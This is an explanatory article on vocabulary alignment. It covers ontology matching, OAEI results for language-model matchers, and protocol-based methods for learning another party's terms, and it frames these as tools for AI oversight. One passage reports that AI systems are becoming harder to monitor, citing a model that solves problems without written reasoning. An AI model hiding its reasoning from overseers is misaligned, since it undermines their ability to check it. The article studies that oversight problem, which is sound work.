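# Learning an AI system's concepts from its behaviour in a shared task

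## Matching vocabularies and the case of no common language

Vocabulary alignment is the problem of working out which terms correspond when two parties, which may be databases, programs or people, describe the same domain in different words. Computer scientists have worked on it mainly so that independently built programs can exchange data. A smaller line of research studies the harder problem of whether two parties can learn each other's terms when they share no language for discussing them, only a task that both know how to do. This matters for AI oversight because an AI system may sort its domain into categories for which its overseers (the people responsible for understanding and checking what it does) have no words. Vocabulary alignment is a different problem from "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

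### Ontologies, mappings and alignments

A party's ontology is the set of categories and relations it uses to describe its domain, and its vocabulary is the set of words it uses for them. In *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*, Atencia and Schorlemmer give the example of a customer's program booking travel with a travel agency's program. The customer's program uses the terms *return*, *single* and *accommodation*, while the agency's uses *roundTrip*, *oneWay* and *hotel*.

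A mapping is one pair of terms taken to correspond, such as *return* and *roundTrip*. A vocabulary alignment is a set of mappings, often with a confidence value on each. An alignment for the booking, with made-up values, might be (*return*, *roundTrip*, 0.95), (*single*, *oneWay*, 0.9), (*accommodation*, *hotel*, 0.6). The last value is lower because the pair is only roughly right. The agency's *hotel* is narrower than the customer's *accommodation*, which also covers hostels. A translation is more demanding than an alignment because it must pair every term of one vocabulary with some term of the other, including terms that have no good match.

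### How matching normally works

A matching program, or matcher, normally takes two whole ontologies as input and returns an alignment before the parties exchange any messages. The easiest evidence to use is the label. A matcher can look for identical names, or count the letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. This works for *hotel* and *hotels* but not for *single* and *oneWay*.

When labels don't help, a matcher can use the structure of the ontologies. In the booking example, a customer who wants a single flight gives only the departure details, while one who wants a return flight also gives a second date and time. If the agency's ontology attaches a second date to *roundTrip* but not to *oneWay*, a matcher can pair the terms correctly even if the labels look nothing alike. A matcher can also compare shared instances. If both programs list the same flights, and those filed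 under *return* in one list are filed under *roundTrip* in the other, the terms probably correspond. *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2020) describes an algorithm of this type by Wang and Gasser, in which two agents send each other instances and a clustering method compares how each agent groups them. A matcher can also consult an outside resource, such as a lexical database that lists hotels as a kind of accommodation.

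The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers on common test cases for twenty years. It scores each one against a reference alignment, which experts have usually drawn up by hand. Precision is the share of the matcher's mappings that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the matcher found. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

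One of the oldest tests of vocabulary matching pairs 2,744 categories of mouse anatomy with 3,304 categories of human anatomy. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that a matcher called LogMapLLM returned 1,324 mappings in the 2025 round with a precision of 0.964, so about 1,276 were correct. The reference holds roughly 1,516 correct mappings, which gives a recall of 0.842. The F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.899.

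The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a matcher cannot get a good F-score through high precision alone. A baseline that pairs only identical names had a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.622, which gave it an F-score of 0.766. Simple string comparison therefore finds more than three-fifths of the correct matches in this test.

### Language models as matchers

LogMapLLM adds a large language model to an older system, LogMap. Agent-OM, also new, is built around language models. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes its entry in eight tracks, with one version running on commercial models and a cheaper one on open-source models. The F-scores below come from the organisers' results. For the two medical tests, they are the scores of matchers that had no training mappings.

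| Test | Agent-OM | LogMapLLM | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse anatomy | 0.92 | 0.899 | 0.941 (Matcha) |
| Conference organisation | 0.61 | – | 0.65 (ALIN) |
| Disease terms (NCIT and DOID) | 0.753 | 0.907 | 0.908 (LogMap-Bio) |
| Tumour terms (SNOMED and NCIT) | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.782 (LogMapLLM) |
| Digital humanities thesauri | 0.43 | – | 0.64 (Matcha) |
| Archaeology, ten language pairings | 0.33 | – | 0.33 (Agent-OM) |

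So the language-model matchers were competitive but not clearly better than the rest, and the organisers see a plateau in the long-running tracks. Entries closed on 30 September 2025, so the models behind these scores are well over a year old, and stronger ones may do better. On the anatomy test, the organisers also computed recall with identical names left out. LogMapLLM scored 0.588 and Agent-OM 0.698, compared with 0.82 for Matcha. Agent-OM's clearest advance was across languages. It was the first system to return any mappings between the French and Italian archaeology vocabularies, though its F-score there was only 0.22.

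Two other tracks matter more for what follows, and the organisers' tables for them don't include Agent-OM or LogMapLLM. In the first, matchers had to recognise when a category was broader or narrower than another, as *accommodation* is broader than *hotel*, or when the two only overlapped. On industrial product catalogues, which classify the same goods at different levels of detail, every system tested had an average F-score below 13 per cent, even under a measure that gives credit for partly right answers.

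In the other track, the items to be matched have no labels. They are statements that patients on certain drugs, with certain genetic factors, may experience certain effects. Each statement is a node in a graph, linked to its drugs, genes and effects, so a matcher can identify it only by its neighbours. None of the systems the organisers tried could do the task. The versions of LogMap paired no statements. When the organisers added labels, LogMap did produce alignments, but changing a statement's neighbours made no difference to them, so Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that it was using only the labels. Matcha could pair unlabelled statements in a sample of two but ran out of memory on the real test. This is one track with few systems, and some of the failures were crashes. Still, the results suggest that much of the success elsewhere depends on people having named the categories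 on both sides.

### What the methods take for granted

Comparing labels requires names in languages the matcher can handle, comparing structure requires access to both ontologies, and an outside resource helps only if someone has already entered both vocabularies in it. Asking a person for help assumes even more, because that person must know both vocabularies, and where such a person exists, much of the problem is already solved. OAEI runs a test in which a matcher can ask a simulated user about doubtful pairs. On the conference test, the F-score of the matcher ALIN rose from 0.665 without help to 0.79 with a user who never errs, but fell to 0.574 with a user who is wrong three times in ten.

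Software agents that keep their ontologies private can negotiate instead. Chocron and Schorlemmer review work by several groups in which agents propose correspondences, object to them and argue until they agree. For this the agents need a meta-language, a language they already share and can use to talk about what their terms mean. "By *single* I mean what you call *oneWay*" and "no, that is something else" are both sentences in a meta-language. This requirement is easy to overlook because people nearly always meet it. But negotiation doesn't explain how the parties came to agree on the meta-language itself.

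Two parties can use objects they both perceive in place of a meta-language. Luc Steels had robots with the same sensors build a common vocabulary through language games about the physical space around them. Jérôme Euzenat's agents classify objects from a common collection and repair their alignment when their classifications clash. Models of how children learn words similarly assume that the child and the speaker are looking at the same scene. All of these methods need something outside the conversation that both parties can, in effect, point to.

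Atencia and Schorlemmer also object to matching ontologies before interaction, even when both ontologies are open to inspection. If matching has to come first, only parties whose ontologies someone has already matched can deal with each other. A match made in advance also misses what a term means at a particular point in a conversation. For example, the price a seller names at the start of a haggle is an opening figure that the buyer is expected to counter, while the same price in a hotel shop is what the article costs. Atencia and Schorlemmer grant that an ontology agreed in advance may work well in a stable domain with a closed group of users, but they object to relying on one where parties come and go.

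### When only the task is shared

Now suppose that the parties cannot read each other's ontologies, see no objects in common and have no shared language in which to ask what a word means. They do, however, know how to carry out a task together.

Chocron and Schorlemmer illustrate the case of no common language with an English-speaking customer in an Italian bar. Both the customer and the waiter know how ordering a drink goes. The waiter asks what the customer would like, and the customer asks for wine or beer. If it is wine, the waiter asks which colour, and the customer says white or red. The waiter knows no English and uses the words *vino*, *birra*, *bianco* and *rosso*. With four words in each language, there are 24 ways to pair them one to one. But the first reply can only be a drink and the second can only be a colour, so there are two ways to pair the drinks and two ways to pair the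 colours, which leaves four possible pairings in all. The waiter can guess among these, act on the guess, and notice over many customers which guesses lead to a completed order.

In the example, the waiter asks about the wine with *tipo?*, which a dictionary would translate as "type?". In this exchange it serves the same purpose as the customer's *color?*, so the two correspond. The parties learn which words correspond in use, and these pairings may differ from a dictionary's.

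Atencia and Schorlemmer treat successful interaction as the condition for agreement on meaning, which reverses the order used when vocabularies are matched in advance. The practical advantages are that the parties send only the messages the task requires, disclose nothing else about their ontologies, and learn the words they need. However, large vocabularies require many interactions. Chocron and Schorlemmer answer that rehearsals between programs need no human involvement and probably take fewer resources than building a dictionary. That is plausible for two booking programs, but less obviously true when one of the learners is a person.

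Even without a common language, the parties must mostly agree on how the task unfolds and be able to tell whether it has succeeded. The method relies on this shared knowledge of the procedure instead of a shared language, so its results can be no better than that knowledge.

### The question for AI

An overseer who asks what an AI system's concepts are may mean any of three things. The first is the signals the system sends, such as words, moves in a game or messages to other programs. The second is the categories its behaviour reveals, meaning the distinctions that affect what it does. The third is the features inside it, which are patterns in its internal activity that track something about its input or situation.

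A program's signals, behaviour and internal features can draw different distinctions. The travel agency's program might use the signal "hotel" in every reply and book hostels and hotels in exactly the same way, even though its internal features distinguish the two. Its behaviour would then reveal only one broad category of lodging. A customer who had learned its vocabulary well enough to complete every booking could still be wrong about how it classifies buildings.

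Current language models already share their overseers' words because they learned from human text. An overseer can ask one in English what it means by a term. The answer may not be faithful to what happens inside the model, but that is a different problem from having no common language. Overseers lack a common language with game-playing systems whose only output is a move, and they lack one for codes that agents develop among themselves and for internal features, including those of language models, that nobody has named. Even in these cases, an overseer is rarely as badly off as the waiter. An overseer and a game-playing system have the rules of the game in common. With a neural network, the overseer can often read every number inside it, which is more access than the customer's program ever has to the agency's. But as with the unlabelled medical statements, the overseer then has plenty of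 connections to inspect and no names.

This problem matters now because overseers may lose the ability to read AI systems' reasoning. Some language models reason in written human language, which overseers can read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, judged this opportunity valuable but fragile. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models had been about 6 minutes.

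A model that does this still uses the same words as the overseer for the problem and the answer, but its intermediate steps have no words attached. To understand those steps, an overseer would need to understand the features inside the model. Working on a task together can teach a waiter that *beer* is *birra*. The question is whether it could also help an overseer match one of these features to a description that people can use, and how the overseer would find out if the match was wrong.

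## The shared task protocol

The waiter in the Italian bar can learn the customer's words because he already knows how ordering a drink works. A protocol records that knowledge in a form a program can follow. It specifies which messages each party may or must send, and when. An interaction is one run through the task, from the first message to the last. Each party has a protocol written in its own words.

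### Protocols that fix every step

Atencia and Schorlemmer write protocols as finite-state machines. Each machine has a set of states, including a start state and one or more final states, and transitions between states. Each transition is labelled with a message, and a party that sends or receives that message moves to the next state.

Chocron and Schorlemmer draw each party's machine in the drinks example with seven states. The only way out of the start state is the waiter's opening question, *to drink?* in her machine and *da bere?* in his. An order for beer then ends the interaction, while an order for wine leads to the question about colour and its answer. So there are only three ways to complete an order.

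Atencia and Schorlemmer tie the meaning of a foreign word to the listener's state when it arrives. A waiter who has just asked *da bere?* has two transitions out of his state, so he must take the reply as *birra* or *vino*, however many other words he knows. They then judge the guess by whether both parties reach a final state. If this never happens when two terms are matched, the terms are unrelated. Suppose the customer says *wine* and the waiter understands *birra*. He has reached the end of his protocol, while she is still waiting for a question about colour. If she says *beer* and he understands *vino*, he asks *tipo?* when she has already finished. Only the correct readings bring both of them to a final state. The test can't distinguish *white* from *red*, though, because either word leads straight to the end.

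The two machines may differ in structure. In Atencia and Schorlemmer's travel example, the agency has an optional message about flexible dates that the customer lacks. Atencia and Schorlemmer define which terms correspond by combining the two machines into one, whose states are pairs of states, one from each party. The combined machine has a transition wherever both parties can make the same kind of move, such as a request from the customer to the agency. A pair is final if both its states are final. Terms correspond when they occur together in a transition on a path to a final pair. The customer's *accommodation* and the agency's *flight* can be paired at the first step, since both are opening requests, but they don't correspond because no path from there reaches a final pair.

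Some of the results are odd, such as the customer's *signOut*, the day of leaving the hotel, being treated as equivalent to the agency's *nights*, the length of the stay. The two terms serve the same purpose at the same point in the booking, but they count as equivalent only because the formal model drops the values that messages carry. A real program expecting a number might well reject a date. Atencia and Schorlemmer describe reaching a final state as a minimal requirement for success, and an interaction can meet it even when the matched terms carry different kinds of value.

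The method also needs a small shared language. The parties must have the same list of speech acts (request, inform, accept and so on), the same roles, and a few signals about the state of the interaction. One party announces that it has reached a final state, and the other confirms or denies that it has too. Either can report a failure when a message fits none of its transitions, and a long silence also counts as failure. None of these signals is about what a word means, so they aren't a meta-language in the sense of the previous section, but they still have to be agreed on beforehand.

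A later version, in Chocron and Schorlemmer's *Attuning Ontology Alignments to Semantically Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Interactions*, requires more agreement about outcomes. Final states have properties expressed in a language that both parties share, and an interaction succeeds only if these properties match. If one of them were the colour of the wine in the glass, the waiter could learn to tell *white* from *red*.

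### Protocols that only set limits

A finite-state machine requires the parties to agree on the exact order of the messages. If the waiter prefers to ask about something else before the colour, his protocol no longer matches the customer's. Chocron and Schorlemmer's 2020 article therefore uses open protocols, which are sets of constraints that allow anything they don't rule out. The constraints are written in ConDec, a language Pesic and van der Aalst designed for describing business processes.

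A message in an open protocol is a word together with its sender, such as C: *beer* for the customer or W: *size* for the waiter. The constraints are formulas of linear temporal logic, a standard logic for statements about sequences of steps. Here each step has one message, and the steps after the end of the interaction are empty. Three operators are enough for the drinks example:

- F *p* means that *p* is true now or at some later step.
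- G *p* means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
- X *p* means that *p* is true at the next step.

They give the four constraints below, where *m* and *n* are messages, → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

| Constraint | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| existence(1, *m*) | Someone sends *m* at least once | F *m* |
| response(*m*, *n*) | After every *m*, *n* follows sooner or later | G(*m* → F *n*) |
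| premise(*m*, *n*) | *n* comes only directly after *m* | G(X *n* → *m*) |
| !correlation(*m*, *n*) | *m* and *n* never occur in the same interaction | F *m* → ¬F *n* |

The formula for premise requires *m* to be the present message at every step where *n* comes next. Taken literally, it allows *n* as the first message, because no step comes before it. But in their proofs, Chocron and Schorlemmer treat that opening as a violation too.

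In this version of the drinks protocols, the waiter's question *tipo* is about the size of the beer, whereas in the finite-state version it was about the colour of the wine.

| Customer's protocol | Waiter's protocol |
|---|---|
| existence(1, W: *to drink*) | existence(1, W: *da bere*) |
| premise(W: *to drink*, C: *beer*) | premise(W: *da bere*, C: *birra*) |
| premise(W: *to drink*, C: *wine*) | premise(W: *da bere*, C: *vino*) |
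| response(C: *beer*, W: *size*) | response(C: *birra*, W: *tipo*) |
| premise(W: *size*, C: *half pint*) | premise(W: *tipo*, C: *piccola*) |
| premise(W: *size*, C: *pint*) | premise(W: *tipo*, C: *media*) |
| – | !correlation(C: *birra*, C: *vino*) |

The waiter must at some point ask what the customer wants, and the customer can order beer or wine only in direct reply. An order for beer obliges the waiter to ask about the size at some later point, and the customer can name a size only in direct reply to that. The waiter has one further rule, that nobody orders both beer and wine. (The 2020 article prints the waiter as the sender of *vino* in this rule. Its explanation concerns what the customer orders, and an earlier version of the rule has the customer in both places.)

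Both vocabularies also contain a word for water (*water* and *acqua*). No rule mentions it, so either party may say it at any time. Chocron and Schorlemmer point out that these protocols record only the order of messages, not the purpose of the task or the nature of the things discussed. The parties learn only from when the other side says a word.

### What a single message can break

A message is possible if the parties can still complete the interaction after it without breaking the protocol. A message violates a constraint if it makes that constraint impossible to satisfy. If the waiter has asked *da bere* and hears an unknown word, he can test each word he knows against these definitions. The reply can't be *media* or *piccola*, because a size may come only directly after *tipo*. The other five words of his vocabulary remain possible, including some that make little sense as replies,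 such as *da bere*, because no rule excludes them. If he has asked *tipo*, the reply can't be *birra* or *vino*.

The finite-state waiter had only two candidates at the same point in the interaction. Open protocols are easier for two parties to share, but an agent learns less from each message, and one protocol may not be enough to determine what every word means. Chocron and Schorlemmer's agents therefore perform many different tasks and accumulate evidence from all of them. The next section explains how they turn lists of possible messages into confidence values.

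Only some constraints, such as premise, can fail in the middle of an interaction. If the customer says *pint* directly after *to drink*, no later message can repair the violation. The ban on ordering both beer and wine is similar, because the second order breaks it for good. Existence and response can fail only at the end. After an order for beer, the waiter must ask about size, but he can do so at any time before the interaction is over. Chocron and Schorlemmer prove that existence, response and positive correlation (if one message occurs, so must the other) are the only constraints in their set that can fail only at the end, and that a single message can break any of the rest.

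This limits what a listener can conclude. When a reading breaks a premise, the listener knows at once which word to doubt, or at worst which two or three. But if an obligation is still unmet at the end, the listener may have misread any of the words, or the partner may have stopped because no message was possible.

Obligations can still rule messages out indirectly. For example, a bar's rules might oblige the waiter to ask about the size after an order for beer, oblige the customer to ask for the bill at some point, and forbid a question about size and a request for the bill in the same interaction. An order for beer breaks none of these rules by itself, but it leads to a question that makes the compulsory request for the bill impossible, so nobody can order beer there. The definition of a possible message excludes such an order because it requires that the parties be able to complete the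 whole interaction.

A limit on the length of an interaction lets agents draw conclusions from obligations sooner. Suppose both parties know that an order takes at most three messages. The waiter has asked *da bere*, the customer has said *beer*, and one message is left. The customer's protocol requires a question about size, so if the waiter now says *tipo*, she can conclude that it means *size*. Chocron and Schorlemmer tested such limits in simulations with vocabularies of eight words and protocols of six constraints, some of which could be judged only at the end. The agents needed an average of about 181 interactions to learn the whole translation without a limit, and about 97 with one.

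### When two protocols are compatible

Two protocols are compatible if they allow exactly the same interactions once the words have been translated. Write Int(P) for the set of all complete interactions that satisfy a protocol P. The customer's protocol P<sub>C</sub> and the waiter's protocol P<sub>W</sub> are compatible if there is a translation τ from his words to hers, and a translation τ′ from hers to his, such that

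Int(P<sub>C</sub>) = τ(Int(P<sub>W</sub>)) and Int(P<sub>W</sub>) = τ′(Int(P<sub>C</sub>)).

The definition compares what the two protocols allow, so their rules can differ as long as they have the same consequences.

The two drinks protocols fail this test. Under the customer's protocol, the customer can say *wine* when the waiter asks what she wants, *beer* when the waiter asks again, and *pint* when the waiter asks about the size. The Italian translation of this interaction contains both *vino* and *birra*, so it breaks the waiter's extra rule.

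No translation can make the two protocols compatible. The waiter's protocol is a translated copy of the customer's with one added rule, which excludes at least one six-message interaction, so he allows fewer six-message interactions than she does. A translation replaces words but keeps the number of messages the same, so it can't turn his smaller set into her larger one. The protocols become compatible, with the obvious translation, if the customer's protocol also bans ordering beer and wine together.

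Compatibility lets each party use its own protocol as a guide to the other's. As long as both have understood every message so far, they agree on which messages are possible next, though they may use different words for them. So if the waiter's protocol rules out a reading of a message, the customer can't have meant it. After a misunderstanding this no longer holds, and a party may reject a correct reading because of an earlier mistake.

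### What the parties have to share

Chocron and Schorlemmer's method rests on four main assumptions:

1. The parties agree on a set of tasks, and whenever they interact, both are doing the same one.
2. For each task they have compatible protocols.
3. Each party uses its words consistently, so that one translation works for all the tasks.
4. Each party can recognise when the other has finished.

The two versions of the drinks example show how the third assumption could fail. If a waiter used *tipo* to ask about colour in one task and about size in another, the customer would have no single translation to find. The fourth assumption replaces the announcements in Atencia and Schorlemmer's method. A party that is satisfied with the interaction stops talking, and after an agreed period of silence the other party knows the interaction is over.

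There are also three smaller conditions: the parties know who speaks next, most messages arrive, and each word has exactly one counterpart. Chocron and Schorlemmer assume the last mainly for convenience, since two words that have the same role in all the protocols could be treated as one.

Chocrón's doctoral thesis on these methods, *A Pragmatic Approach to Translation* (2018), adds two conditions. Both parties must take a word's meaning to lie in its role in the interaction, and each must assume that whatever the other says follows the protocol. A customer who ignored the rules would give the waiter false evidence, and he would be unable to tell that the fault was hers. An overseer who tried to learn an AI system's terms this way would likewise be relying on the system to follow the protocol.

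The method works only on concepts that the AI system communicates through the protocol's messages. An overseer and a chess program allow exactly the same games, so the rules of chess meet the second assumption. But the messages in chess are moves, whose names the overseer already knows. The categories the program uses to choose a move never appear as messages, and the rules don't constrain them. To use the method on one of these categories, the overseer would first need a task in which the program has to signal it.

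### When the protocols agree only in part

In practice, the parties are unlikely to agree exactly on a procedure. Chocrón notes that even ordering a coffee can go quite differently from one European country to another, with staff asking different questions. It is less clear how much the protocols can differ before the method fails. According to *Vocabulary Alignment in Open and Heterogeneous Interactions* (Chocrón, 2017), parties whose protocols differ in a few details can still learn, though more slowly, because later evidence corrects their mistakes. If the protocols differ greatly, there is nothing to learn, since no translation would let the parties do the task together.

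In *Vocabulary Alignment for Agents with Flexible Protocols* (2017), Chocron and Schorlemmer tried to deal with the cases in between by giving each constraint a weight from 0 to 1, which is the penalty for breaking it. A weight can represent how strongly a party objects to a breach, or how sure the party is that the rule applies. In their drinks example, the rules that both sides hold have weight 1. The waiter's rule against ordering beer and wine together has weight 0.5 because he is sometimes willing to accept the combination.

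Under weighted rules, a party can accept any message by incurring a penalty, so every message is possible and the definition of compatibility no longer applies. The parties look for the translation with the lowest penalty, because no single translation is correct. When the listener receives a word, it lowers its confidence in each reading according to the weights of the rules that the reading would break. For example, if a reading breaks the waiter's 0.5 rule, he halves his confidence in it, then rescales his confidence values so that they again sum to 1.

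Chocron and Schorlemmer ran two sets of simulations. In the first, the two agents had protocols with no planned similarity, vocabularies of four words, and six or eight rules each. They practised for up to 30 interactions and then had 20 more in which they couldn't learn anything new. Agents with more practice incurred lower penalties. Chocron and Schorlemmer didn't compare the agents' translations with the ones that had the lowest possible penalties, so the experiment doesn't show how close the agents came to the best result.

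The second set is closer to the case of the waiter and the customer. Both agents had the same eight rules, each with a weight of 0.8, and up to two further rules of their own. To succeed, they had to find the translation that fitted the common rules within 100 interactions and keep to it for 15 interactions in a row. This became harder as the rules they didn't share became more numerous and heavier. Extra rules slowed them down even when the total weight stayed the same. Chocron and Schorlemmer suspect this happened because agents avoided any message that broke one of their own rules. Additional rules left them with less to say and may have made the interactions too alike to be informative.

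They call these experiments preliminary, and they didn't test whether weights work better than the original method, which treats occasional differences between protocols as noise. Their 2020 article still lists relaxing compatibility as future work.

Even with weights, the waiter can also come to doubt a correct reading. Suppose he has correctly understood *wine* as *vino*, and the customer then orders a beer as well. The correct reading of *beer*, *birra*, breaks his rule, so he becomes less confident in that reading. He and the customer disagree about what people may order, but he records the disagreement as doubt about what *beer* means. Other interactions, in which she orders only beer, can restore his confidence. If she always ordered both, he would keep getting evidence against the correct reading.

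## Learning the mapping from which messages the protocol allows

A learner can rarely tell what a foreign word means from one exchange, so it has to combine evidence from many. In Chocron and Schorlemmer's method, each learner keeps a table of confidence values for every pairing of a foreign word with one of its own words. After each message, it lowers its confidence in the readings that the protocol forbids.

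### How the learner updates its confidence

The simplest version of the method, which they call "simple", works as follows.

1. When the learner hears a foreign word for the first time, it gives every word in its own vocabulary the same confidence. With *n* words, each starts at 1/*n*.
2. It works out which of its own words would be possible messages from the partner at this point.
3. It multiplies its confidence in each impossible reading by 1 − *r*, where *r* is a punishment between 0 and 1. It leaves the other values alone. In the main experiments *r* is 0.3.
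4. It divides all the values for the foreign word by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
5. It adopts the possible reading with the highest confidence and chooses at random if there is a tie.

Within one interaction, the learner never gives two foreign words the same reading, and it keeps each reading it adopts. If the partner repeats a word and the adopted reading is no longer possible, the learner breaks off the interaction.

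Suppose the waiter has asked *da bere* and the customer answers *beer*, a word the waiter has never heard. For simplicity, he considers only *birra*, *vino*, *piccola* and *media*, each with a starting value of 0.25. His protocol excludes the two sizes at this point, so he multiplies their values by 0.7 and gets 0.175 for each. He then divides all four values by their sum, 0.85, which gives about 0.294 for each drink and 0.206 for each size.

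He still has no reason to prefer *birra* to *vino*, so he guesses. A different task may help him tell which one *beer* means. If the bar's lunch protocol forbids wine, and the customer says *beer* when he asks what she would like at lunch, he can rule out *vino* too.

| Confidence that *beer* means | *birra* | *vino* | *piccola* | *media* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first hearing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
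| After the evening order | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| After the lunch order | 0.373 | 0.261 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

When the values start equal, the confidence in a reading is always proportional to 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of times the reading was impossible when the word arrived. So the simple learner chooses the possible reading that has been excluded the fewest times. For any *r* strictly between 0 and 1, the size of the punishment affects the learner's choices only if the starting values are unequal, as they are when the learner begins with an alignment from another source.

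### What an earlier misreading does to later evidence

The waiter can't safely set his confidence in a forbidden reading to zero, because he and the customer may have misunderstood each other earlier. Suppose he asks *da bere*, the customer says *water*, and he takes it to mean *vino*. He asks again and she says *beer*. The correct reading is *birra*, but his protocol forbids ordering both beer and wine. Because he believes she has already ordered wine, he lowers his confidence in the correct reading.

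She may also misunderstand one of his questions. She may then give an answer that his protocol forbids at that point, and he will draw a false conclusion even if he has understood every word she said.

Chocron and Schorlemmer deal with this by adapting Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *s* be the probability that both parties have understood everything so far. With probability *s*, the forbidden reading is certainly wrong. With probability 1 − *s*, the learner can conclude nothing and should keep its old confidence, *ω*. Together these give

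new confidence = *s* × 0 + (1 − *s*) × *ω* = (1 − *s*) × *ω*.

The learner can't calculate *s*, because it can't see how the partner has interpreted its own words. The simple learner instead uses a constant, the punishment *r*. With *r* = 0.3, it assumes every conversation has a 30 per cent chance of having gone right so far. The correct reading can then survive some false evidence. It ends up ranked highest if the protocol excludes it less often than each of the alternatives.

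A more elaborate learner, the "reasoner", looks at which rule a reading would break and which earlier reading that rule depends on. In the example, the rule against combining beer and wine excludes *birra* only if *water* really did mean *vino*. So the reasoner takes its confidence in *beer* = *birra* and subtracts an amount proportional to its confidence in *water* = *vino*:

*ω*(*birra*, *beer*) := *ω*(*birra*, *beer*) − *r* × *ω*(*vino*, *water*)

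Here *r* is 1 divided by the number of words in the vocabulary, which is 1/7 for the waiter. Suppose his confidence in *beer* = *birra* is 0.14. If his confidence in *water* = *vino* is only 0.15, he subtracts about 0.02 from the 0.14. If it is 0.9, he subtracts about 0.13, which leaves his confidence in *birra* near zero. The less confident the reasoner is in the earlier reading, the less it subtracts from the later one, but it doesn't lower its confidence in the earlier reading.

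Some violations don't depend on how anyone understood an earlier word. If the customer says two things in a row, the second can't be a size, because a size must come directly after something the waiter has said. The waiter knows he hasn't spoken in between, so he sets his confidence in both sizes to zero. In other cases the reasoner can't tell which message to doubt, for instance because the rule depends on something it said that the partner may have misunderstood. It then uses the simple learner's proportional punishment. Chocron and Schorlemmer advise keeping every value above zero if messages can get garbled, because a reading with zero confidence never recovers.

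### Choosing words in order to learn

The learners described so far pick any message the protocol allows. But a customer who always orders wine will learn less than one who chooses orders likely to lead to an informative exchange. Many rules apply only after someone has said a particular word, so an agent can give itself more chances to learn by saying such words more often. Chocron and Schorlemmer tested two ways of doing this. "Students" prefer words that restrict what the partner may say next, and "teachers" prefer words that restrict what they themselves may say next. Both make each of these words twice as likely as other possible messages until they have said it.

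Suppose a bar has a rule that the waiter doesn't ask about sizes after the customer has asked for the bill. A customer who behaves as a student asks for the bill early, because she can then exclude *size* as a reading of anything he says. But she can't check whether he understood her request. If he didn't, he may still use *tipo* to ask about the size, and she will count that as evidence against the correct reading.

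A customer who behaves as a teacher might order wine early so that the waiter can use the rule against having both drinks to exclude *birra* as a reading of her later words. Here the waiter both interprets the earlier word and draws the conclusion, so if he understood the word correctly, his conclusion is correct too. Chocron and Schorlemmer write that he gets no information if he misunderstood it. That is a little too optimistic, since the waiter who mistook *water* for *vino* drew a false conclusion. Still, teaching requires only that the listener has understood the speaker, whereas a student relies on an interpretation it can't observe. In the experiments, teaching always helped, while the student strategy wasn't consistently better than choosing words without such a preference.

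### How many interactions learning takes

In these experiments, a program generated protocols by adding random constraints to a vocabulary, keeping each one only if the whole set could still be satisfied. The partner's protocol was an exact translation of the learner's. Each pair of agents worked through a series of tasks that all used the same translation. After every interaction, Chocron and Schorlemmer compared the agents' preferred readings with the true translation and counted the agents as having learned it when the F-score reached 1. The main set used vocabularies of 12 words, protocols of 6 to 12 constraints and up to 300 interactions. Each type of agent had 100 runs.

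The reasoner learned faster than the simple learner, and teaching made both faster. The differences were largest when the protocols had few constraints, because an agent with little information has to use it well. Chocron and Schorlemmer also tested an established method, Randomized Weighted Majority, which applies the same punishment as the simple learner but picks each reading with a probability proportional to the agent's confidence in it. This method always did significantly worse, because an agent that keeps trying unlikely readings keeps misunderstanding its partner, which makes its evidence about other words less reliable.

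The most precise figures come from experiments with eight words and give the average number of interactions the agents needed to find the whole translation. "Mixed" protocols include both rules that a single message can break and obligations that can fail only at the end of an interaction.

| Learner | Protocols | 6 constraints | 8 constraints | 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Only rules one message can break | 117.72 | 87.92 | 69.72 |
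| Simple | Mixed | 180.88 | 116.64 | 82.78 |
| Simple, ignoring the obligations | Mixed | 215.82 | 149.26 | 125.9 |
| Reasoner | Mixed | 164.14 | 112.4 | 96.1 |
| Logical | Mixed | 310.82 | 203.5 | 157.84 |

More constraints make learning faster because they exclude more readings. Reasoning about blame helps less than Chocron and Schorlemmer's comparison on mixed protocols suggests, because they compared the reasoner with a simple learner that ignores obligations. With eight constraints, the reasoner needed 112.4 and that simple learner needed 149.26. A simple learner that takes obligations into account when working out which messages are possible needed 116.64, and with ten constraints it was faster than the reasoner.

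They also tried to learn from obligations that were still unmet at the end of an interaction, either by punishing the readings the agent had adopted or by rewarding readings that would have met the obligation. If the partner should have said *buy* and apparently never did, at most one of the words it used meant *buy*, so most of the rewards go to wrong readings. Rewarding readings that did meet an obligation had a similar problem. Neither approach significantly improved the results, and some variants made them worse.

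The logical learner in the table starts with a list of every possible one-to-one translation and deletes those that contradict what it has observed, instead of using confidence values. It needs whole translations because its evidence often concerns combinations of word pairs. After the exchange about water and beer, for example, the waiter can't delete either *water* = *vino* or *beer* = *birra*, but he can delete every translation that contains both. With *n* words there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 translations, which is 40,320 for eight words and about 479 million for twelve. A table of confidence values needs only *n*² entries, or 144 for twelve words. The logical learner could handle at most eight words before it ran out of memory on the server.

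This learner was also slower to find the answer, partly because it learns nothing from a violation that might be due to the partner's misunderstanding. But it also faced a stricter test, since it had to eliminate every translation but one, whereas the other learners only had to rank the correct readings first. When a logical learner has one translation left, that translation must be correct, provided the assumptions about the protocols hold. The simple learner and the reasoner may have the right answer, but nothing in their rankings confirms it. The experimenters could check only because they had the true translation, which an overseer learning an unfamiliar system's terms would not have.

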